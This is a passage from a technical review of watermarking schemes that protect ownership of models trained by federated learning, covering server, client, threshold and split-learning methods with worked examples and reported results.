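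*EmbTracker* (2026) applies the same division of roles to generative language models, which first turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The server picks a secret trigger and trains only its embedding. Text without the trigger never uses that embedding, so the marked model should handle such text exactly as before. WAFFLE instead retrains the whole network and relies on small steps to limit the side effects.

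Clients in these systems often train and send back only small add-on modules, which also helps the watermark survive. In *EmbTracker*, the server gives each client a different trigger.

*FedOT* (2026) watermarks latent diffusion models, which generate images. As before, the server is trusted and clients may save and resell intermediate models, but here the evidence comes from the model's output. The server embeds a string of bits in each model it distributes and later tests whether one of those models produced a suspicious image. An owner could then detect misuse from published images without access to the stolen model.

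### Who gets to claim the model

A server-side watermark supports only the ownership claim of whoever holds its key. *FLClear* describes a malicious server that declares itself the sole owner and sells the model, despite the clients' contributions. The clients have no evidence of their own to dispute this claim. How serious this is depends on the project. Sakhnovych contrasts a phone application, where thousands of users each contribute little data and have a limited claim to the model, with a project where a few organisations pool large datasets and probably own the model together.

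Tekgul and colleagues suggest that the server could give each co-owner a separate part of the trigger set. They acknowledge that the set would have to grow in proportion to the number of owners, and that accuracy might fall. For example, twenty hospitals with 100 triggers each would need a set of 2,000. The hospitals would still depend on the server to embed their triggers and not to keep a private set.

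The other assumptions are also less likely to hold in joint projects. A hospital or bank may have enough data to remove the watermark; Tekgul and colleagues estimate that a client with more than a tenth of all the training data could do so. Even where one company clearly owns the model, a single shared mark does not identify the client that leaked it, so Xu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues have the server give each client a different copy.

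### When the server cannot read the model

WAFFLE works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the average of the local models. It does not work with homomorphic encryption if only the clients can decrypt that average, because the server then can't check how the model labels the triggers, which determines whether to retrain and when to stop. With trusted hardware, the retraining could in principle run inside the protected area if the owner can load the trigger set there.

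Sakhnovych recounts an argument by Liu and colleagues that the central server often does not belong to the model's owner and that the clients may have good reason to hide the model from it. A watermarking scheme that requires the server to read the model would then remove a protection the clients want.

Split federated learning partly avoids this problem. It divides the network so that the server holds some layers and each client holds others. During training, a client passes its data through its first layers and sends the outputs, called activations, to the server. The server returns gradients, which the client uses to adjust those layers.

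*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) uses this arrangement to mark the server's own layers. The server embeds a string of bits by training on the watermark and the main task together, much as Uchida and colleagues did. This method needs no triggers, which would take a lot of work to make here because they would have to imitate the clients' activations. The bits are stored in batch normalisation layers, the type that WAFFLE's retraining damaged. Here the layers learn the watermark while real client data passes through them, so their statistics still fit the main task.

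*Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the harder case, in which the server wants to mark layers that it cannot read. The server chooses a secret statistical pattern for the activations and adjusts the gradients it returns so that the client's layers learn to produce that pattern. Training with those gradients embeds the watermark in the client's part of the model without revealing the client's data, labels or parameters. The method depends on the server supplying the gradients. In ordinary federated learning, each client computes its own, and a server that can't read the model has no comparable way to mark it.

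## The case for clients marking their local models

With a server-side watermark, clients depend on whoever runs the server for evidence of ownership. Hospitals that train a diagnostic model together, for example, may not accept that, since they supply the data and most of the computing power. A malicious server could claim the model as its own, and *FLClear* warns that it could also alter the model to erase the clients' contributions.

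A client that watermarks its local model keeps the key, so it can later test a suspect model without the server's help. It embeds the watermark while training on its own data, so it can mix triggers with real training examples in each batch, which WAFFLE's server can't do.

Some of these schemes assume that one client owns the model and the others only help to train it. Other schemes let every client embed its own watermark.

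### One owner among the clients

*Secured federated learning model verification* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to watermark a model during encrypted training. The server can't read the model at that stage, so the model's owner adds the watermark by taking part as a client and training the model to recognise noise patterns designed in advance.

A largely overlapping team, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), developed the idea in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*. Their main addition deals with dilution. One client, the initiator, owns the trigger set and strengthens its own contribution:

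1. The initiator decrypts the global model and trains it on the trigger set.
2. It subtracts the global model from the result to get its update.
3. It multiplies the update by $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of clients in the project and $n$ is the number the server selects per round.
4. It encrypts the enlarged update and sends it to the server, which combines it with the others without reading any of them.

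Suppose the server selects ten of 100 clients, all with equal amounts of data, so the scaling factor is 100/10 = 10. As in the earlier averaging example, the initiator's training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and the other clients don't change it. Without scaling, the new global value would be 0.52. With scaling, the initiator reports a change of 2.00 instead of 0.20, so the global value becomes 0.50 + 2.00/10 = 0.70 and the global model receives the whole change in one round.

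That exact result is a coincidence of the numbers. Cancelling the effect of averaging over ten equal clients takes a factor of ten because the server selected ten. The ratio $N/n$ instead reflects how rarely the server selects any one client. The two factors agree here only because 100 is ten times ten, as other cases show:

| Clients | Selected per round | Factor $N/n$ | Global value after one round (started at 0.50, initiator wants 0.70) |
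|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.508 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 2.50 |

Over many rounds, the factor gives the initiator the same average influence as an unscaled client that takes part every time. When the server selects few clients from a large pool, that influence comes in rare, very large jumps, as in the last row.

### Side effects of scaling

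Scaling enlarges the whole update, including any quirks of the initiator's own data if it trains on that data too. With 100 clients and ten selected, the initiator's update has a weight of 1 in the new global model, more than the other nine updates' combined weight of 0.9. An update that improves a neural network can make it worse when it is ten times as large. Yang and colleagues treat the choice of scaling factor as a trade-off between a strong watermark and an accurate model. They ran experiments with 100 clients but do not state how many the server selected per round, so it is unclear how much scaling their results involve.

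The initiator can't choose when the server selects it. In the example, it has a 35% chance of missing all of the last ten rounds, during which the other clients' training gradually weakens the watermark.

Encryption prevents the server from noticing and discarding the unusually large update. It also protects a malicious client that multiplies its update, which is a known way to plant a harmful backdoor in a federated model.

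Scaling also works only if one or a few clients do it, so twenty hospitals with equal claims to a model would need another method. If all ten selected clients multiplied their updates by ten, the average update would be ten times too large, and training would probably break down.

### FedIPR: a private watermark for every client

Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, let each client embed its own watermark at ordinary strength. They assume that the server and the other clients follow the rules but may try to learn whatever they can from what they see. Before training, client $k$ creates a secret key with these parts:

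- a message $B_k$, a string of $N$ bits ($N$ now stands for bits, no longer for clients);
- a location $S_k$, which specifies the parameters that will carry the message;
- a matrix $E_k$ of numbers for reading the message from those parameters, much like the secret matrix of Uchida and colleagues;
- a trigger set $T_k$ of secret inputs with chosen labels.

The client never shares the key during training. It embeds both kinds of watermark by adding two terms to the loss it minimises on its own machine:

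$$L_k = L_{D_k} + \alpha_k L_{T_k} + \beta_k L_{B_k}$$

The first term, $L_{D_k}$, is the ordinary loss on the client's data. The second, $L_{T_k}$, measures how badly the model reproduces the trigger labels, and the third, $L_{B_k}$, measures how far the message is from being readable. The factors $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ weight the watermark terms, and a client that wants no watermark sets both to zero. The client then sends its local model to the server, which averages the models as usual and needs no information about the watermarks.

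Li and colleagues use adversarial examples as triggers. These are ordinary pictures with small distortions calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. The client adds a few to each batch of real pictures.

The message goes into the normalisation layers. After such a layer has rescaled its signals, it multiplies each channel (the output of one filter) by a trained number $\gamma_i$, the scale parameter. The client combines these parameters into one projection per bit, $b_j = \sum_i \gamma_i E_{ij}$, and the sign of the projection gives the bit. The third loss term is

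$$L_{B_k} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(\mu - t_j b_j,\ 0)$$

where $t_j$ is the bit the client wants, written as +1 or −1, and $\mu$ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the client wants +1. A projection of −0.3 costs 0.4, and a projection of 0.1 or more costs nothing. Once every projection has cleared the margin, this term stops pulling on the model. The loss of Uchida and colleagues always keeps pulling a little.

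Li and colleagues chose the scale parameters because earlier research had found that they hold watermarks well. Clients embed the message while training on real data, which avoids the damage that WAFFLE's retraining did to layers with these parameters.

Clients make up for dilution by repeating the embedding whenever they train. In the earlier example, averaging left one client's projection at −0.22, so the bit was still wrong. If the client trains the projection back up to +0.5 in every round and the others don't disturb it, the bit becomes correct in the global model after five rounds. Li and colleagues trained their image networks for 200 rounds.

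Each client can verify its watermark without help from the server or the other clients, either by reading its message from the suspect model's parameters or by querying the model with its triggers. The client does have to show its key to anyone it wants to convince.

### How many clients' messages fit

When several clients embed watermarks in the same parameters, their messages can conflict. If two clients used the same matrix to embed the messages 010 and 101, every projection would have to be both positive and negative. Separate secret matrices make such a direct conflict unlikely, but the parameters can still hold only a limited number of watermark bits.

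Suppose a model has only two scale parameters, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. One client needs $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ to be positive, and another needs $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$ to be negative. The values 1 and 2 satisfy both conditions, which together force $\gamma_2$ to be positive. If a third client's bit requires a positive $\gamma_2$, it is already embedded. If it requires a negative $\gamma_2$, it can be embedded only if another client loses a bit. With random messages, the third bit is compatible with the first two half the time.

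The capacity theorem of Li and colleagues generalises this. Let $K$ be the number of clients, $N$ the number of bits each client embeds, $M$ the number of scale parameters that carry the messages, and $\eta_F$ the detection rate, which is the fraction of all the bits that are read correctly. The theorem assumes that the clients' matrices contain no avoidable redundancy, a condition that random matrices almost always satisfy.

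- If $KN \le M$, some setting of the parameters gives every client its full message, so $\eta_F = 1$.
- If $KN > M$, some setting achieves at least

$$\eta_F \ge \frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

Li and colleagues work through a case with ten clients, 100 bits per client and 600 scale parameters. The bound for these 1,000 bits is (1,000 + 600)/2,000 = 0.8. The parameters can satisfy 600 of the bits with certainty, and on average half of the other 400 come out right, for a total of 800.

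A client that recovers 80 of its 100 bits still has strong evidence, because an unrelated model would match at least 80 of 100 random bits with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. But the bound is an average over all clients, so one client could recover fewer bits than another. The theorem also shows only that a suitable setting exists, not that training will find it or that the model will still perform its task well with that setting.

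The scale parameters are few because each channel has only one. In the version of AlexNet that Li and colleagues used, the three layers that carry messages contain more than two million ordinary weights but only 896 scale parameters. For ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the number is 2,048. Li and colleagues recommend more than 40 bits per client. At 40 bits each, AlexNet has room for 22 clients without conflict and ResNet-18 for 51, while ten thousand clients would need 400,000 scale parameters. FedIPR therefore suits a group of hospitals or banks much better than a phone keyboard with a vast number of users. Li and colleagues leave large-scale use to future work.

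### Detection and accuracy in FedIPR's experiments

In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues had ten clients with unevenly distributed data train AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Each client embedded 80 triggers and a message, and the researchers varied the message's length. The third column below shows the result of applying their theorem to each case.

| Bits per client | Bits in total | Minimum from the theorem | Bits read correctly | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
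|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 100% | 99.80% | 89.76% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 94.8% | 99.61% | 89.50% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 79.9% | 94.24% | 89.46% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 72.4% | 87.14% | 88.53% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 67.9% | 77.14% | 88.60% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 64.9% | 75.36% | 88.43% |

Detection falls once the messages exceed the 896 available parameters, but more slowly than in the worst case. The small shortfall in the first row is probably due to competition with the main task, an effect the theorem doesn't include. Even in the last row, a client recovers about 225 of 300 bits, and the chance of an unrelated model matching that many is less than one in a billion billion.

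Triggers were easier to accommodate. With five, ten or 20 clients and between 50 and 300 triggers per client, the models gave the chosen label for 97.56% to 99.93% of triggers on average. In the largest case, one network memorised nearly all of 6,000 triggers from 20 clients. Li and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks. Rates were lower in some cases when they added noise for privacy or used robust aggregation, particularly for triggers.

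The messages cost more accuracy than the triggers did. With 20 clients, the results were:

| Task | No watermark | 100 triggers per client | 50 bits per client | 100 bits per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.72% | 91.53% | 90.89% | 90.62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.52% | 76.32% | 75.12% | 74.29% |

Li and colleagues describe the loss as at most 2%, but the last entry is 2.23 percentage points below the unmarked model. They suggest that the messages confine training to a smaller set of possible parameters. The loss is larger than in WAFFLE's original experiments. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the project. A group of banks might accept a two-point loss in exchange for evidence that each bank controls, while a hospital consortium might refuse to make a diagnostic model any worse.

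Triggers have a drawback that accuracy figures don't capture. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that clients who manipulate their data to embed a secret pattern cause non-intuitive predictions. The other participants receive a model with these planted errors and don't know which inputs cause them, because every client keeps its triggers secret.

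### Exposing free riders

A client that never trains also never embeds a watermark, so a missing watermark can expose such a free rider. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 honest clients and two free riders, one that resubmitted earlier models and one that added random noise to the global model. The server checked each client's local model for that client's message of 20, 40 or 60 bits. Within 30 rounds, it read nearly all the honest clients' bits correctly, while its accuracy on the free riders' bits stayed near 50%, the level of chance. A free rider with a 20-bit message would match 18 or more bits by luck about once in 5,000 attempts.

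The check works well against these two free riders, but neither tried to defeat it. The loss term for the message depends only on the scale parameters and the key. A free rider could therefore take the global model, adjust a few hundred scale parameters until its message is readable, and send the result back, using no training data and very little computing. It could also learn its own triggers without real data, as WAFFLE's server does. A watermark therefore doesn't show that a client did any useful work. A missing one is a reason to investigate, but honest clients can also fail the check because FedIPR lets them opt out of watermarking.

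To run the check, the server must know each client's key and read its local model. That gives up some of the secrecy that FedIPR is meant to provide, and it rules out both secure aggregation and encryption that hides local models from the server. The server could look for the messages in the global model instead, but it would still need the keys.

Because watermarks are easy to embed, they also can't show how much an honest client contributed. A hospital with 500 scans can embed as long a message as one with 50,000. If both recover their messages from a stolen model, they have evidence only that each took part in training it. Clients who want to divide revenue in proportion to their data need another record of their shares, such as a contract or a signed log of each round.

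Clients can also use embedded signals to check on the server. Even with secure aggregation, a malicious server can leave out a client's update or tamper with it. Existing protections rely on cryptographic proofs that require a lot of computation for large models. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) instead have clients embed a backdoor signal in their updates and look for it after aggregation. The signal is strong enough for an immediate check, and later training erases it through catastrophic forgetting. This keeps old signals from accumulating in the model, but a client that wants to prove ownership years later still needs a lasting watermark.

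### FLClear: a picture instead of a string of bits

*FLClear* criticises schemes such as FedIPR because they avoid collisions only by limiting the number of clients. It replaces the bit string with a picture, such as a hospital's logo, that the client can reconstruct from the model.

An image classifier turns a picture into a short list of scores, one per class. Most of its layers multiply their input by a table of weights, and the same table can be used in the other direction. A layer that turns 3,072 colour values into ten scores has 30,720 weights, which can also turn ten numbers into 3,072 colour values. Reversing every layer this way gives the transposed model, which takes a short list of numbers and produces a picture. The transposed model shares all the classifier's trainable parameters, although it isn't a true inverse. Training it to draw a logo therefore embeds the logo in the classifier.

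Each client proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a secret list of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for each class. This list, the extraction vector $v$, is its main key.
2. It chooses a picture $I$ of the same size as the images the classifier works on.
3. It makes several hundred variations of $v$ by adding random noise. Those that remain close to $v$ count as positive examples, and the rest count as negative ones.
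4. It trains the transposed model to draw the picture for positive examples and something else for negative ones, while training the classifier on its ordinary data.
5. It sends the classifier's parameters to the server, which averages them as usual.

A contrastive loss, which rewards similar results for some inputs and different results for others, drives the fourth step:

$$L_c = y\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(T(v^+), I)\big) + (1-y)\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{SSIM}(T(v^-), I) - m\big)$$

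Here $T$ is the transposed model, $v^+$ and $v^-$ are a positive and a negative example, and $y$ sets the balance between the two terms. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The margin $m$ is the resemblance that a wrong key may produce without penalty. *FLClear* reverses the last subtraction in its formula, which would reward resemblance produced by wrong keys, up to the margin. The version above matches the paper's written explanation. The second term is meant to make the picture harder to forge. The client minimises $L_{main} + \lambda L_c$, where $L_{main}$ is its ordinary loss.

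The client must also store the batch normalisation statistics from its watermark training. The transposed model processes lists of numbers rather than photographs, so its layers need separate statistics to produce the picture correctly. The client never shares these statistics, which act as a second part of the key.

To verify a suspect model, the client builds the transposed version from that model's parameters, inserts the stored statistics and inputs $v$. If the logo appears, the client has found its watermark. This is white-box verification, and the scheme has no equivalent of FedIPR's triggers, which can test a model behind an online service.

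### Does the picture avoid collisions?

FedIPR's clients all embed their watermarks in the signs of the same few hundred model parameters. In *FLClear*, each client instead trains the whole network to give a particular output for a particular input. Networks routinely learn many such pairs, and the pairs interfere little with one another if the inputs are different enough. In one test, 20 randomly drawn vectors had low similarity to one another, and their watermarks occupied clearly separate regions of the network's internal representation.

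This explanation is plausible and supported by experiments, but it has no capacity theorem like FedIPR's. Its weak point is the length of the key, since a ten-class model gives each client a vector of only ten numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Among 20 random directions in ten dimensions, one or two of the 190 pairs would typically have a similarity above 0.7. Clients can't easily prevent this without comparing their secret keys. With 100 classes, such near-matches are very unlikely.

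The experiments used 10 to 50 clients and four image tasks, each with a different network. With $\lambda = 1$, the reconstructed pictures had an SSIM of 0.98 on MNIST, 0.96 on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 0.92 on CIFAR-100. The classifiers were about as accurate as they were without watermarks. On CIFAR-100, similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.88 as the number of clients grew, so the model may have slightly less room for each picture. ClearStamp, an earlier scheme for ordinary, centralised training, also uses a transposed model, but its watermark accuracy was only about 40% when applied to federated learning.

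Results depended on the settings. With $\lambda = 0.1$, similarity on MNIST was 0.38, even though the classifier was just as accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, similarity ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on $y$ and $m$. Clients would need to test their settings before relying on them, because a bad choice would not show up in the model's ordinary performance.

A picture can also carry a message if each small patch stands for a bit. The image size limits the message to 784 bits for MNIST's grey images and 3,072 bits for CIFAR's colour images. In tests with such patterns, between 0.65% and 2.44% of bits were wrong. The limit applies to each client separately, whereas FedIPR's clients had to share 896 parameters in AlexNet.

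Embedding the picture added between 1.7 and 5.3 seconds to each training round, and the watermark took more rounds to learn than the main task. On the harder tasks, similarity settled between 0.8 and 0.9 after about 100 rounds. A copy stolen early in training may therefore contain only a blurred picture.

*FLClear* presents visible verification as an improvement on statistical thresholds because people can recognise a logo at a glance. That helps when the logo is sharp, but when it is damaged, the scheme relies on a minimum structural similarity (SSIM) score, which is also a threshold. FedIPR's bit counts look less impressive, but they come with an estimate of how often an unrelated model would pass by chance.

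### FedIPR in working software

FedIPR has moved beyond research code. WeBank, the Chinese online bank where most of the FedIPR researchers worked, started FATE, an open-source platform for federated learning. *FATE-LLM* (2023) extends the platform to large language models and names FedIPR, the method of Li and colleagues, as its protection for intellectual property. The project's documentation, *FATE LLM*, lists "Protect the IP of LLMs using FedIPR" as a feature.

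Listing a feature is weaker evidence than having used it to settle a dispute, and FedIPR's published tests used much smaller models. For language, Li and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact network, to classify text and embedded only bit messages in it. A model that writes text needs different triggers from a classifier because it has no fixed set of classes.

FATE-LLM also encourages clients to use LoRA, which trains only small add-on modules and normally freezes the rest of the model, including the normalisation layers. An implementation of FedIPR therefore has to train those layers as well or embed the messages elsewhere.

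## The case for one watermark shared by the group

When each client has its own watermark, any one of them can claim ownership of the model alone. Suppose five hospitals train a diagnostic model together and each embeds a private message. One of them could offer the model to a buyer and show its message as proof of ownership without mentioning the other four. The message would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that anyone else took part.

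One argument for a shared watermark is that clients who train a model together should also prove ownership of it together. In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas (2026) have all $K$ clients embed a single watermark that any group of at least $t$ clients can verify, but no smaller group can. A hospital could still sell its copy of the model, but it couldn't use the watermark to claim to be the sole owner.

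A shared watermark is easy to build if the clients trust one another completely and all hold the same secret key, as in *PPFL-RDSN*. But each client can then verify the watermark alone, pass the key to an outsider, or erase the watermark by reversing the change it made to the weights. Threshold watermarking keeps the shared watermark but divides the key among the clients.

### A key that takes three hospitals to use

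The key, $\tau$, is a list of random numbers, one for each weight that carries the watermark. It describes a direction in parameter space, the space of all possible settings of the weights. Each weight should rise a little if its entry is positive and fall a little if it is negative.

Bakr and colleagues divide the key with Shamir secret sharing, a cryptographic method from 1979. With a threshold of three, a trusted dealer draws a random parabola for each entry of the key, choosing it so that its height at 0 is that entry. Hospital 1 receives the height at 1, hospital 2 the height at 2, and so on. Three points determine a parabola, so any three hospitals can work it out and read off its height at 0. Two hospitals can't, because for every possible value of the entry, some parabola passes through their two points and has that value as its height at 0. A higher threshold $t$ needs a polynomial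 of degree $t-1$ instead of a parabola.

For a model with only two weights and the key (1, −2), the dealer might draw the parabolas $1 + 2x - x^2$ and $-2 + 4x - x^2$.

| Hospital | Shamir share | Multiplier when all five take part | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | (10, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −10 | (−10, −20) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | 10 | (−20, 10) |
| 4 | (−7, −2) | −5 | (35, 10) |
| 5 | (−14, −7) | 1 | (−14, −7) |
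| Sum | | | (1, −2) |

The multipliers, known as Lagrange coefficients, are public and depend only on which hospitals take part. Each hospital multiplies its Shamir share by its multiplier to get an embedding share, and the five embedding shares add up to the key. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 alone would use the multipliers 3, −3 and 1. For the first entry, this gives 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, the correct value.

The example uses ordinary numbers to stay readable. Standard Shamir sharing uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which guarantees that two shares reveal nothing about the secret. Wrapping also avoids the severe rounding errors that large multipliers would cause in floating-point arithmetic. For 128 clients, the largest multiplier is about 2 × 10³⁷.

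After handing out the shares, the dealer deletes the key and publishes a commitment, a sealed record that anyone can later use to check a reconstructed key. Clients who don't trust a dealer can create the key themselves. Each client draws a random list of numbers and uses its own polynomial to split the list among all the clients. The key is the sum of these lists, but nobody ever computes it. Each client adds up the pieces it receives to get its Shamir share and keeps its original list as its embedding share. The total data exchanged grows with the square of the number of clients.

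### Embedding the key without revealing it

The project page for *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (2026) describes what happens in each training round:

1. Each client trains the model on its own data and measures the size of the resulting change, $\lVert \Delta\theta_k \rVert$.
2. It calculates a scale for the watermark, $s_k = c\,\lVert \Delta\theta_k \rVert\, e_k$. Here $c$ is the chosen watermark strength, and $e_k$ is a running average of the client's update sizes.
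3. The clients add up their scales through secure aggregation, which reveals only the total, $s$.
4. Each client multiplies its embedding share $w_k$ by $s$ and adds the result to its local model $\theta_k$.
5. The server receives only the sum of these altered models, again through secure aggregation, and computes the next global model.

For equally weighted clients, the result is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\theta_k + s\,w_k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \theta_k + \frac{s}{K}\,\tau$$

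The first term is the ordinary average, and the second moves it along the key. If each of the five hospitals has a scale of 0.001, the total is 0.005. Hospital 4 adds 0.175 to the first weight and hospital 2 subtracts 0.05 from it, but these large changes mostly cancel. After averaging, the first weight rises by 0.001 and the second falls by 0.002, in line with the key. The server never has access to the key or any one client's contribution, and each local model contains only its client's share.

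The scale adapts because updates are usually large early in training and small later. A push of fixed size could be too weak to have an effect at first and strong enough to disturb the model near the end.

### Testing a suspect model

To verify the watermark, the clients measure how far the suspect model's weights, $\theta_s$, point along the key. They multiply each weight by the matching entry of the key and add up the products, written $\langle \theta_s, \tau \rangle$. They can do this without putting the key back together, because each client can make the calculation with its own Shamir share, $\sigma_i$:

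$$\langle \theta_s, \tau \rangle = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \langle \theta_s, \sigma_i \rangle$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the multipliers for the clients taking part. Suppose the two weights of the suspect model are 0.4 and −0.3. Hospital 1 gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, hospital 2 gets −0.2 and hospital 3 gets −1.1. With the multipliers 3, −3 and 1, these combine to 1.5 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 1.0. The full key gives the same answer, 0.4 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−2) = 1.0.

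Dividing by the lengths of the two lists turns this number into a cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on how large the weights are. The last step compares it with the scores of unmarked models:

$$z = \frac{\cos(\theta_s, \tau) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the cosine similarity for unmarked models. To estimate them, Bakr and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset and compared each network with 2,000 random directions. The average was almost zero. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was about 0.009, so even a cosine similarity of 0.036 gives $z = 4$, the level they require.

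An unrelated model reaches that level by chance about once in 31,000 tests. This rate has a better mathematical basis than the rates for many trigger sets. If the entries of a key are independent and normally distributed, so is its product with any fixed model, however unusual the model's weights. The calculation requires that the clients drew the key at random, without reference to the suspect model. One in 31,000 is far more lenient than WAFFLE's limit of 2⁻⁶⁴. A group that scans thousands of models would need a higher threshold, and at $z = 6$ the chance falls to about one in a billion.

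The group should also be careful about which models it agrees to test. If someone submits a fake "model" with the weights (1, 0), the result is the first entry of the key, and repeating the trick would reveal the rest. Clients can guard against this by inspecting suspect models first and keeping the exact scores private.

### Why separate keys fade and a common key does not

Suppose $K$ clients each push the model by the same amount along their own random key. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so one client's push has almost no effect along another client's key. After averaging, each key keeps only $1/K$ of its client's push. The average push shrinks less, to about $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the original length, but it doesn't point along any one client's key. With 16 clients, the average push is a quarter of the original length, and each key keeps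 a sixteenth of its client's push.

With a common key, the embedding shares always add up to the same direction, however many clients there are.

Bakr and colleagues compared the two arrangements with between 4 and 128 clients. They trained ResNet-18 for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and repeated each experiment three times with different random starting points. They gave the separate keys an advantage by setting $c$ to 0.1 for those keys and 0.025 for the common key. The separate keys still fell below $z = 4$ with 16 or more clients, while the common key remained detectable on all three datasets with 128 clients.

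The comparison isolates the effect of sharing a key, because both arrangements use the same embedding rule. It doesn't show that every scheme with separate keys fails at 16 clients. FedIPR's clients adjust the model until their messages become readable, instead of adding a change of a fixed relative size. Li and colleagues recovered nearly all of the triggers from 20 clients.

### The cost in accuracy

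A stronger watermark gives a higher $z$-score but lowers the model's accuracy. With 32 clients, Bakr and colleagues measured:

| Watermark strength $c$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 88.08% | 61.33% | 53.98% |
| 0.025 | 87.93% | 61.31% | 53.67% |
| 0.050 | 87.62% | 60.47% | 53.51% |
| 0.075 | 87.36% | 59.55% | 53.45% |
| 0.100 | 86.89% | 58.80% | 52.59% |

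At a strength of 0.025, the largest loss was 0.31 percentage points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. At 0.100, the model lost 2.53 points on CIFAR-100. The written discussion gives that loss as 4.6 points, which doesn't match the measured 2.53, but the lowest setting, 0.025, is better by either figure. Since 0.025 was also enough for 128 clients, the group has little reason to accept the larger losses unless it expects determined attempts to remove the watermark.

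### What the protocol assumes

The test is white-box, so the group can't use it on a model that a thief offers only as an online service.

The clients also have to follow the protocol. If hospital 4 in the example leaves out its embedding share, the remaining shares add up to (−34, −12) instead of (1, −2), and the model moves away from the key. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing which client caused the problem. Bakr and colleagues assume that clients may be curious but don't cheat, and leave protection against saboteurs to later work.

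An honest client whose connection fails can cause the same damage. If the clients know beforehand who will take part in a round, they can use the multipliers for that subset, as long as it has at least $t$ members. The version without a dealer is less affected by a dropout, because each embedding share is a small random part of the key. If one of five shares is missing, the others still supply about 80% of the push along the key on average.

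The measurements above come from image classifiers trained on evenly distributed data. That is an easy case for federated learning, and the hospitals in the example would probably have different kinds of patients. A May 2026 revision of the paper added tests on uneven data and on fine-tuning language models.

The group also has to choose a threshold $t$. Any $t$ clients can prove where a model came from, but they can also pool their shares, rebuild the key and subtract the watermark. Raising the threshold means more clients must conspire to remove the watermark, but fewer are needed to block a legitimate proof. With a threshold of three, the five hospitals can still verify the watermark if two of them close or refuse to help. With a threshold of five, a single hospital that has sold the model could stop the others from proving where the model came from.

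### Joint marks that leave each member its own proof

Other schemes combine the clients' claims without making them depend on one another. *FedCIP* (2023) joins the messages of all clients in a training period end to end, so eight clients with ten bits each produce a group watermark of 80 bits. An unrelated model would match one client's ten bits by chance once in 1,024 tries, but all 80 only once in about 10²⁴. Presenting their evidence together therefore makes the clients' case much stronger, although the total length still grows with the number of clients and uses up the model's capacity.

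*FedZKP* (2023) keeps the watermark the same length for any number of clients. Each client draws a secret and computes from it a public value that is hard to reverse. The server condenses all the public values into one hash, a short digital fingerprint. Before training, each client checks that the hash includes its own value. The clients then embed the hash in the model, and each can later use its secret to claim ownership without the others. However, the server and every client know the embedded hash, so a dishonest member would know exactly what to erase. Threshold sharing is designed to avoid this weakness.

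Merkle-Sign gives co-authors the most independence, because each can prove its claim without help from the others or the server. In *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021), the server embeds a separate key for each co-author and combines fingerprints of all the keys into a single published value. A co-author proves its claim by revealing its own key and a few of the other fingerprints, from which anyone can recompute the published value. This suits a consortium whose members may leave or fall out, but a threshold scheme is a better fit if they mainly fear that one of them will act without the others' knowledge.

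### Separate watermarks for the server and the clients

The server's operator, who is in none of the client groups described so far, may also have a claim to the model because they might have designed the network or paid for the computing. Fang, Gai and Yu (2024), in *A Joint Client-Server Watermarking Framework for Federated Learning*, suit the watermarks to each side's position by having the clients embed white-box watermarks and the server a black-box one. Each side can verify its own without the other. The server uses continual learning, a set of techniques for adding new knowledge without losing the old, to limit the kind of forgetting that occurred during WAFFLE's retraining.

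Independent watermarks still let one side make a claim alone, but they make a false claim of sole ownership easier to challenge, because the other side can produce evidence too.

In split federated learning, each client holds only the lower layers of the network, so the watermarking work has to be divided differently. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* introduces a scheme called RISE. In one of the paper's setups, the clients' part of ResNet-18 had about 84,000 parameters and the server's part had 11 million. The server also computes the loss, so clients can't add a watermark term to it as they do in FedIPR.

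RISE therefore uses a white-box message for the server and triggers for the clients, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues chose. A client picks a secret pattern and a target class, stamps the pattern on a small fraction of its training images and labels them with that class. Through ordinary training, both parts of the network then learn to associate the pattern with the class.

The researchers compared RISE with their own adaptation of FedIPR to split learning. On CIFAR-10 they found:

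| Clients | Accuracy without watermarks | Accuracy with RISE | Client triggers recognised, RISE | Client triggers recognised, FedIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.85% | 81.78% | 99.32% | 100.00% |
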